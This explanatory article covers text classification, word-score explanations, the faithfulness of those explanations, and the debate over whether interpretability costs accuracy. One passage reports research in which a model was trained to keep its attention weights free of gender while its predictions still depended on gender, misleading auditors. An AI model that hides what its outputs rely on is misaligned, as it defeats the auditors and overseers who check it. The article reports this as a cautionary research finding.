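# Accuracy and interpretability in text classifiers: can word-by-word explanations be combined with the best accuracy?

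## What a text classifier does and what a word score is

Text classification assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories, called labels or classes. Email programs use it to separate spam from ordinary mail, companies use it to sort reviews into positive and negative, and social platforms use it to find hate speech. Researchers have also built classifiers that pick out forum posts by people who may be depressed. People who rely on these systems want the labels to be right, and many also want to know which words produced a label. The usual explanation is a list of word scores. Each score measures how far one word pushed the classifier towards or away from the label. The most accurate classifiers are mostly neural networks with a hundred million or more adjustable numbers, and researchers dispute whether a classifier that people can explain word by word has to be less accurate.

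### From text to label

One way to build a classifier is to write rules by hand. The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a rule that labels a text positive if it contains "love" without "don't" in front. Such rules stop working when the data change, and words combine in too many ways for anyone to write them all down. Most classifiers therefore learn from examples. People collect texts, attach the correct label to each and split the collection into a training set and a test set. An algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its labels on the training set fit the given ones. The algorithm doesn't use the test set, so the results on that set show how well the classifier handles new texts.

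The classifier first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or, in modern networks, pieces of words. It then uses the tokens to compute a logit, its raw score for a label, which can be any positive or negative number or zero. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the logit z into a probability p. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of +2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. When there are more than two classes, the classifier computes one logit for each, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1.

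Jurafsky and Martin work through a film review that calls the film hokey and second-rate but praises the cast and the music. They describe the review by six numbers, each with a weight: 3 for the words from a list of positive words (weight 2.5), 2 for the words from a list of negative words (−5), 1 for the presence of "no" (−1.2), 3 for pronouns such as "I" and "you" (0.5), 0 for the absence of an exclamation mark (2), and 4.19 for the logarithm of the review's length (0.7). They multiply each number by its weight, then add the products and a constant of 0.1. The result is a logit of 0.83, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive.

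In a real classifier the weights come from training. The training algorithm measures the classifier's error on a text as the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. For this review the error is 0.36 if the true label is "positive" and 1.2 if it is "negative". The algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process on other texts many times.

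### Accuracy, macro-F1 and the state of the art

Accuracy is the share of test texts that receive the right label. It misleads when one class is rare. If 50 of 1,000 posts are hateful, a classifier that labels every post harmless is 95% accurate but finds none of the hateful ones. Many papers therefore report an F1 score for each class, which combines precision and recall. For the hateful class, precision is the share of posts labelled hateful that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The classifier that labels every post harmless has an F1 of 0.97 on harmless posts and 0 on hateful ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.49.

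A bag-of-words classifier counts the words in a text and ignores their order. It has a weight for each word in each class. To classify a text, it adds up the weights of the text's words for each class and picks the class with the highest total (O'Connor, 2024, *Logistic Regression for Text Classification*). Logistic regression and naive Bayes are two common methods of finding the weights. Some versions also count pairs of neighbouring words, so that "not happy" can have its own weight.

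A transformer is a neural network in which the representation of every token depends on the other tokens. The best-known one for classification is BERT, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in *Masked Language Models*. The original English version splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, represents each token as a list of 768 numbers, and passes these lists through 12 layers. In every layer, each list takes in information from all the others on both sides, so "happy" has one representation in "so happy" and another in "not happy". BERT's developers pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words by having it predict tokens that they had hidden or swapped. To turn BERT into a classifier, an engineer adds a final layer that computes the logits, then fine-tunes the whole network by training it further on labelled examples of the task. The final layer is a weighted sum, as in a bag-of-words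 classifier, but the 768 numbers it adds up no longer correspond to single words.

"State of the art" on a dataset means the best reported result on its test texts. The kind of classifier that achieves it varies by dataset. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three fine-tuned networks of the BERT family with two large language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both since superseded), which received only written instructions and at most a few examples. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the best language model reached a macro-F1 of 96.5 and the best fine-tuned network 94.8. On AG News, a set of news texts sorted into four topics, the fine-tuned network led by 94.6 to 91.4. A bag-of-words classifier can also beat a fine-tuned network. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) found that on 20 Newsgroups, a noisy collection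 of posts from twenty discussion groups, naive Bayes reached 71.2% accuracy and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller BERT, reached 67.2%. A much larger fine-tuned network, Qwen3-8B, reached 76.3%.

Accuracy differences of a point or two between papers are not very reliable, because the papers often use different data under the same name. DistilBERT scored 94.1% on AG News when Valdes Gonzalez trained it on 120,000 articles, and 90.6% when Sada and colleagues trained it on 10,000 and tested it on a different sample. The official test labels for SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, are not public. *TextNCA* (2026), a paper on a new network design, follows the usual practice of reporting results on 872 development sentences, while Valdes Gonzalez split off a new test set of 10,103. Small test sets also add noise. Sada and colleagues ran the large language models on only 500 texts per dataset,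 so chance alone can move an accuracy of 89% by almost three points in either direction.

### Word scores and the "not happy" example

Word scores are also called attributions. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that computes them, and two of its defaults matter for reading any score. The library scores whole words, because word pieces are hard to interpret. It also measures a word's effect on the logit instead of the probability because, under softmax, a word that raises one class's logit lowers the probability of every other class, even if the word has no bearing on them. With two classes, another reason to prefer logits is that the same change in the logit can change the probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to a logit of 0 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but adding 2 to a logit of 4 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.998.

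Even with these choices made, a word may have no single score. Suppose a classifier detects positive mood, and someone adds "not", "happy" or both to a neutral text:

| Words added to the neutral text | Logit for "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 |
| "happy" | +2 | 0.88 |
| "not" | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| "not" and "happy" | −2 | 0.12 |

The score of "happy" in the text that contains both words depends on how it is calculated. Adding "happy" to the neutral text raises the logit by 2, which suggests a score of +2. Deleting "happy" from the text with both words raises the logit from −2 to −0.5, which suggests a score of −1.5. The average of the two is +0.25. All three numbers correctly describe the classifier, but they differ even in sign. For "not", the same three calculations give −0.5, −4 and −2.25.

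If the two words acted separately, the text with both would have a logit of 2 − 0.5 = +1.5, but the classifier outputs −2. The difference of −3.5 is the interaction of the two words and belongs to neither word alone. Anyone who reports one score for "happy" has chosen how to treat this interaction, often without noticing, because the choice is built into the method. LIME, Shapley values and gradients, for instance, treat it differently.

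### Scores inside the computation and scores from outside it

In a bag-of-words classifier, word scores don't have to be estimated, because the weight of "happy" times its count is exactly what the classifier adds to the logit. A fine-tuned transformer has no such number, so a separate procedure has to estimate one, for example by deleting words and recording how the output changes. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, call explanations ante hoc when the same model predicts and explains, and post hoc when a separate explainer is applied to an unchanged prediction model. A bag-of-words weight is also global, meaning it is the same in every text, whereas many post-hoc scores are local and describe only one text.

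*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) makes the same distinction between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which extracts further information from a trained model. Post-hoc explanation is attractive because it leaves the classifier unchanged and so does not reduce accuracy. Lipton describes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time, decomposable if each input and each weight has an intuitive meaning, and algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training behaves, for instance that it will always arrive at the same solution. From here on, a transparent classifier means one whose whole computation a person can read and follow, such as a short set of rules or a table of word scores.

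Lipton warned against calling every simple-looking model interpretable. A sum with tens of thousands of weights is too long to follow in full, and a compact neural network may be easier to grasp. Individual weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. The same problem occurs in text. If "not happy" has no weight of its own, the weight of "happy" partly reflects the effect of "not happy".

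A number also doesn't qualify as a word score just because the model uses it in its computation. Transformers compute attention weights, which set how much each token draws on each other token. For a time, researchers read these weights as built-in word scores, but later experiments cast doubt on that reading. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) concluded that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other.

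### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg's paper is best known for distinguishing an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives two extreme examples of explanations that have one quality without the other. A printout of all of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but no reader would learn anything from it. If someone asked people which words they would go by and presented their answer as the network's reasons, the explanation would be perfectly plausible but would have nothing to do with the network.

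Lyu and colleagues also report a real case in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put as little attention as possible on words such as "he" and "she" while its predictions still depended on gender. Someone who looked at the attention weights would have seen a sensible-looking pattern with no trace of gender, and might have approved the model for use.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the odd highlights would lead them to doubt the wrong answers, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the classifier reached its decisions. An implausible explanation, meanwhile, may still be faithful. If the top-scored words in a film review are "the" and "a", the scores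 may be wrong, or the classifier may really depend on those words because of an accident in its training data.

The problem has grown with large language models, which can give reasons for their labels in fluent prose. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people found such reasons persuasive even when the label was wrong. In *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick labelled sentences from German climate news and gave contradictory reasoning for sentences of similar structure.

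Plausibility is fairly easy to measure. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that annotators of the hate-speech dataset HateXplain highlighted the words that justified their labels, so researchers can compare a classifier's word scores with those highlights. But a good match shows only that the explanation agrees with people. Faithfulness has no agreed measure. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation simpler than the model would ever be strictly faithful, and proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

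### Who asks for word scores

Clinicians want to know when to rely on a prediction. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis that comes with the symptoms supporting it, which a doctor can check against the patient. The check works only if those symptoms actually led to the prediction. Content moderators want to find the offending passage in a long post quickly. A plausible highlight is often enough for that, but a user who appeals a removal is owed the actual reason.

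Auditors check whether a classifier relies on things it should not use, such as gender or race. For them, an unfaithful explanation is worse than none because it can hide that reliance. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the attached explanation shows how the model actually made the prediction.

Researchers use word scores to find faults in their datasets and to form hypotheses, such as which phrases are associated with an illness. Even a faithful score can mislead in these uses. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. A score for "asthma" would have described the model correctly, but a hospital that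 used it to decide who could wait for treatment would have put those patients in danger.

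## Is there a conflict between accuracy and interpretability?

Many researchers assume that a classifier people can understand will be less accurate than one they can't. The best-known illustration of this belief is a chart that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) published in 2016, when it announced a programme on explainable artificial intelligence. The chart plots the performance of several families of learning algorithms against their explainability. Deep neural networks are at the accurate end. Decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, are at the explainable end, and the other methods lie along a falling line between them.

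### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called the chart "fictional" and the idea of a necessary trade-off a "myth". The chart rests on no data, and its axes have no units. Rudin also doubted that anyone could draw such a curve fairly, because it would mean comparing CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give an example of CART doing worse than a newer algorithm, which searches for the best balance of accuracy and size. On a small benchmark called Monk 2, CART's tree had 16 end points and was right on 69% of the test cases, while the newer algorithm's tree had 9 end points and was right on 73%.

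Her other objection is that the chart assumes a fixed dataset. People who build a classifier for real use look at its results, repair the data and train again, and a comparison on a fixed test set misses the gains from this work. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, which included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The significant gains came when the team read its models, found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and reworked the features. The final models with the highest accuracy were short and used meaningful features.

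Rudin's best-known example, COMPAS, is less convincing as evidence about neural networks. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and it can draw on more than 130 factors. A list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. But COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is secret, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if the company published it. A 2018 credit-scoring contest is more relevant. The organisers asked for an opaque model with an explanation added afterwards. Rudin's group entered an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the two kinds of model on that data.

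Rudin's claim is narrower than the word "myth" suggests. She denies that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict, and she relies mainly on structured data, meaning tables in which each column, such as age or number of arrests, is informative. She writes that simple and complex classifiers often do not differ significantly in performance on such data after some preparation of the columns. Rudin and colleagues also concede that making a model sparser, so that it uses fewer features or rules, almost always lowers its accuracy, particularly when the model is extremely small. But they say there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which they define more broadly than sparsity, as any constraint suited to the field that makes a model easier to understand.

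The formula that Rudin uses to train rule lists can sacrifice some training accuracy for sparsity, because it adds a penalty λ to the error rate for every rule. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces training error by at least one percentage point.

### Why accuracy may fall, stay level or rise

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoided the argument over definitions. They let H stand for all the classifiers that a training algorithm may choose from, and H_I for those that people would judge interpretable, whatever their criteria. Requiring interpretability then means making the algorithm choose from the smaller set. In either case the algorithm picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the training set, and its error rate on new texts is a sum of two parts:

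error rate = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error rate of the best classifier in the set. The estimation error is the additional error from choosing a classifier using a limited sample, since the algorithm may pick one that fits chance patterns in that sample.

Every classifier in H_I is also in H, so the best one in H_I can at most equal the best one in H. Shrinking the set therefore raises the approximation error or leaves it unchanged. The estimation error can fall, because an algorithm with fewer classifiers to choose from has fewer chances to fit accidental patterns in the training data. Learning theory gives an upper limit on the estimation error that is roughly proportional to √(d/m), where m is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the classifiers in the set can label in every possible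 way. The VC dimension of H_I is never larger than that of H, so the limit for H_I is no higher, but the estimation error itself may or may not fall.

An invented example shows all three outcomes on a single task. Suppose the best classifier of any kind would make 4% errors and the best interpretable one 7%. Only the number of labelled texts changes:

| Labelled texts | Error with any classifier allowed | Error with interpretable ones only | Effect of the restriction on accuracy |
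|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 + 1 = 5% | 7 + 0.5 = 7.5% | falls by 2.5 points |
| 5,000 | 4 + 5 = 9% | 7 + 2 = 9% | stays level |
| 500 | 4 + 14 = 18% | 7 + 6 = 13% | rises by 5 points |

With more labelled data, the estimation errors shrink towards zero, but the gap of 3 points between the approximation errors remains. A conflict is therefore easiest to see on large datasets, if the gap exists. If some interpretable classifier is as accurate as the best classifier of any kind, restricting the choice to interpretable classifiers does not reduce accuracy at any dataset size. The example would need adjusting for a pretrained network such as BERT, whose estimation error on 500 texts may be far lower than that of a same-sized network trained from scratch.

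In *Trade-offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Agarwal proves that, within his framework, every simple classifier can be replaced by a more complex one that is strictly more accurate and also fairer. This seems to contradict Rudin, but the theorem shows only that the better classifier exists. An algorithm with only 500 texts to learn from may not find it.

Dziugaite and colleagues point out that requiring a classifier to be interpretable can also increase computing time. A person can read a rule of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold, but no known algorithm can find a good one in reasonable time when there are many conditions. The task becomes manageable if the algorithm can write the same rule as one long list of three-way alternatives. With 1,000 yes-or-no features, there are 8 billion such alternatives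 to consider, and the result may be too long for anyone to follow. The two forms give the same labels, so in principle the readable one is just as accurate. The analysis simplifies a good deal by treating every classifier as either interpretable or not, although readers may disagree, and by assuming that this judgment doesn't depend on the training data.

### The price of interpretability

Interpretability usually comes in degrees, so comparing one readable classifier with one unreadable one shows only part of the relationship between interpretability and accuracy. In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) proposed computing the lowest possible error at every level of interpretability. The resulting curve shows how much that error rises with each gain in simplicity. They measure interpretability by the steps someone could use to explain the model to another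 person, such as introducing or changing one weight at a time.

In their main example, a linear model predicts the average test scores of Californian schools. The starting model uses only the share of pupils with subsidised lunches and has a mean squared error of 0.122, on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. The lowest possible error is 0.095. Four steps take the model most of the way there:

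1. Adding the average income of the district leaves the error at 0.122.
2. Correcting the weight for subsidised lunches, now that income is in the model, lowers the error to 0.117.
3. Adding the share of pupils who are still learning English lowers it to 0.099.
4. Adding the school's spending per pupil lowers it to 0.097.

The four steps achieve more than nine tenths of the possible improvement with four of the ten available features. A model with these four features therefore loses almost no accuracy, but an even simpler one loses a lot. The loss of accuracy also depends on how simplicity is measured. Bertsimas and colleagues count both the steps and the errors of the models along the way, because a listener shouldn't have to pass through absurd ones. In a toy example that predicts a child's age from height and weight, the most accurate model gives weight a negative coefficient, since height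 already accounts for most of the growth. Someone who introduced weight first would begin with a model in which heavier children are younger.

For a bag-of-words classifier, the same curve would start with one scored word and add others. It would level off at the error of the best additive classifier. Because the curve covers only additive classifiers, it wouldn't show whether a network did better by using combinations of words.

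### Many equally good models

Rudin explains the success of simple models by arguing that finite data often leave many models almost equally accurate. She uses the term "Rashomon set", after the statistician Leo Breiman's "Rashomon effect", for all the models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. If the set is large and its members differ widely, it probably includes a simple one. Rudin offers this as a hypothesis, and her evidence is that quite different algorithms often score about the same on one dataset.

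In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) restates the idea as a condition, that a trade-off arises only when the set of accurate models and the set of interpretable ones don't overlap. Nobody can know in advance whether they do. The answer also depends on how far behind the best model another model can be and still count as accurate. On the 20 Newsgroups posts, naive Bayes was about five points behind the best network, so it counts as accurate if the margin is six points but not if it is two. Where networks clearly lead every other method, Rudin's evidence for a large and varied set of accurate models is also missing.

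A large Rashomon set also makes word scores harder to interpret. If several additive classifiers are equally accurate but weight their words differently, each list of scores is faithful to its own classifier, but a researcher who relies on one list may mistake an accident of training for a fact about the illness or the authors. Rudin sees the choice of models as an advantage because an expert can pick the most sensible one, though she acknowledges that other researchers disagree.

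### Comparisons outside text

Published comparisons may not be fully reliable. Rudin argues that journals and conferences tend to reject papers with small gains, which encourages researchers to tune their own method carefully and the simple baseline poorly. She also argues that the settings of a single algorithm can matter more than the choice between algorithms.

In 2011, Johansson and colleagues published an early systematic comparison of several methods on 16 classification tasks from biopharmaceutical research. According to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025), the most accurate method was the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The main transparent method, a rule-learning algorithm called Chipper, was less than 5% behind in accuracy on average and less than 0.1 behind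 on AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. These gaps are modest, but if the best method misclassifies 10% of cases, a method four points less accurate makes 40% more errors.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, chose two public policy tasks, predicting which of 1,044 Portuguese pupils would fail and predicting which of 21,613 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. They assumed that the authorities could tutor only a quarter of the pupils and inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they also measured precision among the 25% of cases with the highest scores.

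| Task and measure | Best opaque model | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Pupils, precision in the top 25% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Houses, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Houses, precision in the top 25% | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Measuring only accuracy would have hidden the seven-point gap on the houses, which is the figure that matters to an office with few inspectors. The kind of interpretable model also mattered, since logistic regression was 88% accurate on the pupils and a decision tree only 82%. Two columns in the pupil data, absences and earlier failures, included the year the models were supposed to predict, which made the task easier for all the models.

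Bell and colleagues also tested the other axis of the DARPA chart. They asked 168 people who worked in education and 168 in real estate to predict a model's output for a given case and to name its most important feature. On average, people did no better with the interpretable models than with the opaque ones, and they found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree named the feature at the top. Some participants misunderstood the question about the most important feature, so the results for that question are less reliable. The study measured whether people can tell what a model does, not whether they can check how it does it, which is Rudin's concern and what an auditor needs.

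### From tables to raw text

None of these comparisons used raw text as input. Rudin and colleagues class text, images and sound as "raw" data, in which a single word, pixel or bit isn't useful on its own, and they grant that neural networks have the advantage there. Their case that accuracy and interpretability needn't conflict on raw data rests on neural networks that people have made interpretable, mostly for images. It doesn't support the idea that a short table of word scores will match a transformer's accuracy.

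But a single word, unlike a single pixel, can be good evidence for a label. For example, the word "goalkeeper" suggests that an article is about sport. A bag-of-words classifier turns text into a table with one meaningful column per word, so Rudin's argument partly applies to it. However, the table treats "not happy" as just "not" plus "happy". In the terms of Dziugaite and colleagues, the approximation error of an additive classifier depends on how often such combinations determine the right label. They probably do so more often for sentiment than for topic. The DARPA chart and the results on pupils and houses cannot establish how much accuracy is lost, so that has to be measured on text datasets.

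### Three claims that go by the same name

A trade-off between accuracy and interpretability can mean any of three claims, and evidence for one doesn't settle the others. The most common claim is that transparent classifiers are less accurate. On tabular data, the studies above usually found a gap of between almost nothing and about five points of accuracy. On text, the gap depends on the task, the amount of labelled data, and whether the transparent classifier can score phrases as well as single words.

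People can keep the most accurate network and explain it afterwards without losing accuracy, but as Fazelpour notes, doubts remain about how reliable these post-hoc explanations are. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be identical to the original model and make it unnecessary. Her argument is strongest when a simple model is used to explain a complex one. For example, journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that a model can reproduce another's outputs while using different features. Her argument is weaker against a narrower statement, such as "deleting this word lowers the logit by 2", which can be exactly true, though readers may mistake it for a full account of the decision.

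The remaining claim is that a network can be accurate and interpretable by design. Rudin's example is an image classifier with an extra layer that compares parts of a picture with typical parts from the training images, such as the head of a blue jay. The network adds up the weighted similarities to choose a label, and she reports that such networks are about as accurate as the original networks without the extra layer. A person can read the final sum, but the similarities come from earlier layers that are as hard to follow as those in the original network. A text network could likewise add up one score per word but compute each score from the whole text in a way nobody can trace.

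## Classifiers that add up word scores

To measure how much accuracy text classifiers lose by being transparent word by word, researchers compare transformers with classifiers that only add up word scores. They usually choose logistic regression on word counts. People can check every step of its computation by hand, and on some tasks its accuracy is within a point or two of BERT's.

### From words to a logit

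The classifier computes its logit as

logit = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a value for one word of the vocabulary, and it is zero if the text doesn't contain that word. Each w is the weight of the corresponding word, and b is a constant. A word's score in a text is w times x.

In the simplest version, x is the number of times the word occurs. Most classifiers use TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) instead, which gives high values to words that are frequent in the text but rare in other texts. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, used a common form of it to study a dataset of real and fake news. It has three steps:

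1. The term frequency is 1 + ln(count), so the tenth occurrence of a word adds much less than the first.
2. The inverse document frequency (IDF) is ln((1 + N)/(1 + n)) + 1, where N is the number of training texts and n is the number that contain the word.
3. The program multiplies the two, then divides every product by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that long texts don't get larger values than short ones.

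The training algorithm then looks for the weights that minimise

½ × (sum of the squared weights) + C × (sum of the errors on the training texts)

The first part is a penalty on large weights. Without it, the weight of a word that happened to occur only in positive reviews could grow without limit. C sets how much the errors count relative to the penalty.

As an example, take the sentence "The plot is dull but the acting is superb" and a classifier that drops very common words such as "the", "is" and "but". Suppose that one training review in 5 contains "plot", one in 50 "dull", one in 10 "acting" and one in 100 "superb". With invented weights, the calculation looks like this:

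| Word | IDF | Value x | Weight w | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plot | 2.61 | 0.305 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| dull | 4.91 | 0.574 | −3.0 | −1.72 |
| acting | 3.30 | 0.386 | +0.5 | +0.19 |
| superb | 5.61 | 0.655 | +4.0 | +2.62 |

The scores add up to 0.94. Adding a constant of 0.10 gives a logit of 1.04, which corresponds to a probability of 0.74 for "positive". As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a logit is the logarithm of the odds, so each score can be converted into a factor that multiplies the odds. "Superb" multiplies the odds of a positive label by e^2.62, or about 14, and "dull" divides them by about 6.

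The classifier adds exactly these scores, but deleting a word can change the logit by a different amount. Deleting "dull" raises the logit by 2.31, not by 1.72, because the scaling in the third step then gives the other words larger values. If the classifier uses plain counts without scaling, a word that occurs once has the same score in every text, and deleting it changes the logit by exactly that score. With scaling, the size of a word's score varies between texts, but its sign stays the same.

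### Naive Bayes as a sum

Naive Bayes computes its word scores directly from word counts. A word's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in positive texts to its frequency in negative texts, and the constant is the logarithm of the ratio of positive to negative texts.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through an example with five short training reviews. The three negative ones contain 14 words, the two positive ones contain 9, and the vocabulary has 20 different words. "Fun" occurs once in the positive reviews and never in the negative ones. A frequency of zero would give "fun" an infinite score, so they add one to every count. Its frequency becomes 2/29 in the positive reviews and 1/34 in the negative ones, and its score is the log of their ratio, ln(2.34) = +0.85. "Predictable" and "no" each occur once, in a negative review, and score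 −0.53.

The test sentence is "predictable with no fun". The classifier skips "with" because it has no count for that word. The constant is ln(2/3) = −0.41, so the logit is −0.41 − 0.53 − 0.53 + 0.85 = −0.62, and the probability of "positive" is 0.35. Jurafsky and Martin reach the same label by multiplying probabilities, and taking logarithms turns their product into a sum of word scores.

Naive Bayes is called "naive" because it treats words as independent of each other within a class. This assumption is false for real text and usually lowers accuracy. On Verma's news articles, naive Bayes reached an F1 of 0.956 and logistic regression reached 0.981.

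### Adding phrases

A sum can handle the "not happy" example from the first section if pairs of neighbouring words also have their own scores. Scores of +2 for "happy", −0.5 for "not" and −3.5 for the pair "not happy" reproduce all four logits exactly, and the pair's score is the interaction between the two words.

Jurafsky and Martin describe a simpler way to handle negation. The program puts the prefix NOT_ on every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so "didn't like this movie" becomes "didn't NOT_like NOT_this NOT_movie". "NOT_like" can then have its own negative weight. Unlike a word pair, the prefix also works when other words stand between the negation and the verb.

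Adding phrases doesn't always raise accuracy. Shanto, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *From TF-IDF to Transformers*, report that phrases of up to three words raised accuracy on IMDB film reviews by about four points. Scherp, Diera and colleagues (2022), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, found that such phrases raised accuracy from 76.4% to 77.4% on single sentences from film reviews and from 67.4% to 69.3% on medical abstracts, but lowered it from 94.7% to 93.9% on news in 52 categories. A phrase has to recur in the training texts before its weight is reliable, which may be why the 25,000 IMDB training reviews gave a larger gain than the 7,108 review sentences.

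Adding phrases also makes the list of weights much longer. Allowing pairs increased Verma's vocabulary from 30,473 single words to 175,406 entries without improving F1. Phrases also make the explanation less simple, because "happy" now appears in several entries, and anyone who wants a single score for it has to decide how much of the −3.5 for "not happy" to include.

### How exact scores can mislead

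Logistic regression fits all its weights together, so a word's weight depends on which other words the classifier can use. Suppose that "getty" and "images" always occur together and that the best total weight for the pair is 4. Any two weights that add up to 4 give the same predictions, so the choice between them depends on the penalty, which is half the sum of the squared weights. The penalty is ½ × 16 = 8 for weights of 4 and 0, but ½ × (4 + 4) = 4 for weights of 2 and 2, so each word gets 2. A third word with a weight of 3 then ranks above both, although the pair together changes the logit more. When two words occur together often but not always, small changes in the training data can shift weight from one to the other. Naive Bayes estimates each word's weight separately, so it would give both words the full 4 and count the same evidence twice.

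The number of weights is another problem. Verma's main classifier had weights for 50,000 words and word pairs, about 190 of which appeared in an average article. A chart of the ten highest scores therefore leaves out most of the sum, and can make a classifier look more dependent on a few words than it is. When Verma removed the 1,000 highest-weighted words and every pair that contained one, F1 fell only from 0.981 to 0.926.

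Finally, a word's weight shows how the classifier uses that word, not why a text has its label. All the real articles in Verma's dataset came from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones came from other websites. Even after Verma removed the agency's name, the strongest signs of a real article were words such as "said" and the names of weekdays, and the strongest signs of a fake one included "video" and "featured image". These words reflect the publishers' house styles. On a separate set of fact-checked political statements, the same classifiers could barely distinguish true statements from false ones.

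The scores in this case were faithful, and Verma could see the problem from them. But a journalist who took "video" as a sign of lying would have been wrong. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, found a similar problem when classifying leaked US diplomatic cables. Logistic regression identified the sensitive ones with 99.0% accuracy while the texts still contained secrecy markings such as "(C)" for "confidential". On a cleaned set, its accuracy was 86.3%.

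### Results against BERT up to 2023

Many comparisons use a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up weighted words like logistic regression but uses a different error formula to find the weights. In 2022, Chalkidis and colleagues tested one against BERT on six collections of legal texts. Lin, Chen and colleagues thought the SVM deserved more attention, and in *Linear Classifier* (2023) they ran it again and adjusted the threshold at which it assigns each label. The scores are micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all labels, so common labels count most.

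| Legal texts | SVM (2022) | SVM with adjusted thresholds (2023) | BERT (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases, violations found | 64.5 | 68.6 | 71.2 |
| European human rights cases, violations alleged | 74.6 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| US Supreme Court opinions | 78.2 | 78.9 | 68.3 |
| EU laws | 71.3 | 74.7 | 71.4 |
| Contract clauses | 87.2 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| Unfair terms of service | 95.4 | 95.1 | 95.6 |

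BERT can process at most 512 tokens, and the court documents are much longer. Chalkidis and colleagues therefore split them into as many as 64 segments and combined the results with a second transformer. When Lin and colleagues ran BERT in the standard way, its score on the human rights violations fell from 71.2 to 61.9, below the SVM's. That run took five hours on four graphics processors, including the search for good settings, whereas the basic SVM took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor. Lin and colleagues suggest that linear methods do well on these collections because the documents are long enough for word counts to be informative.

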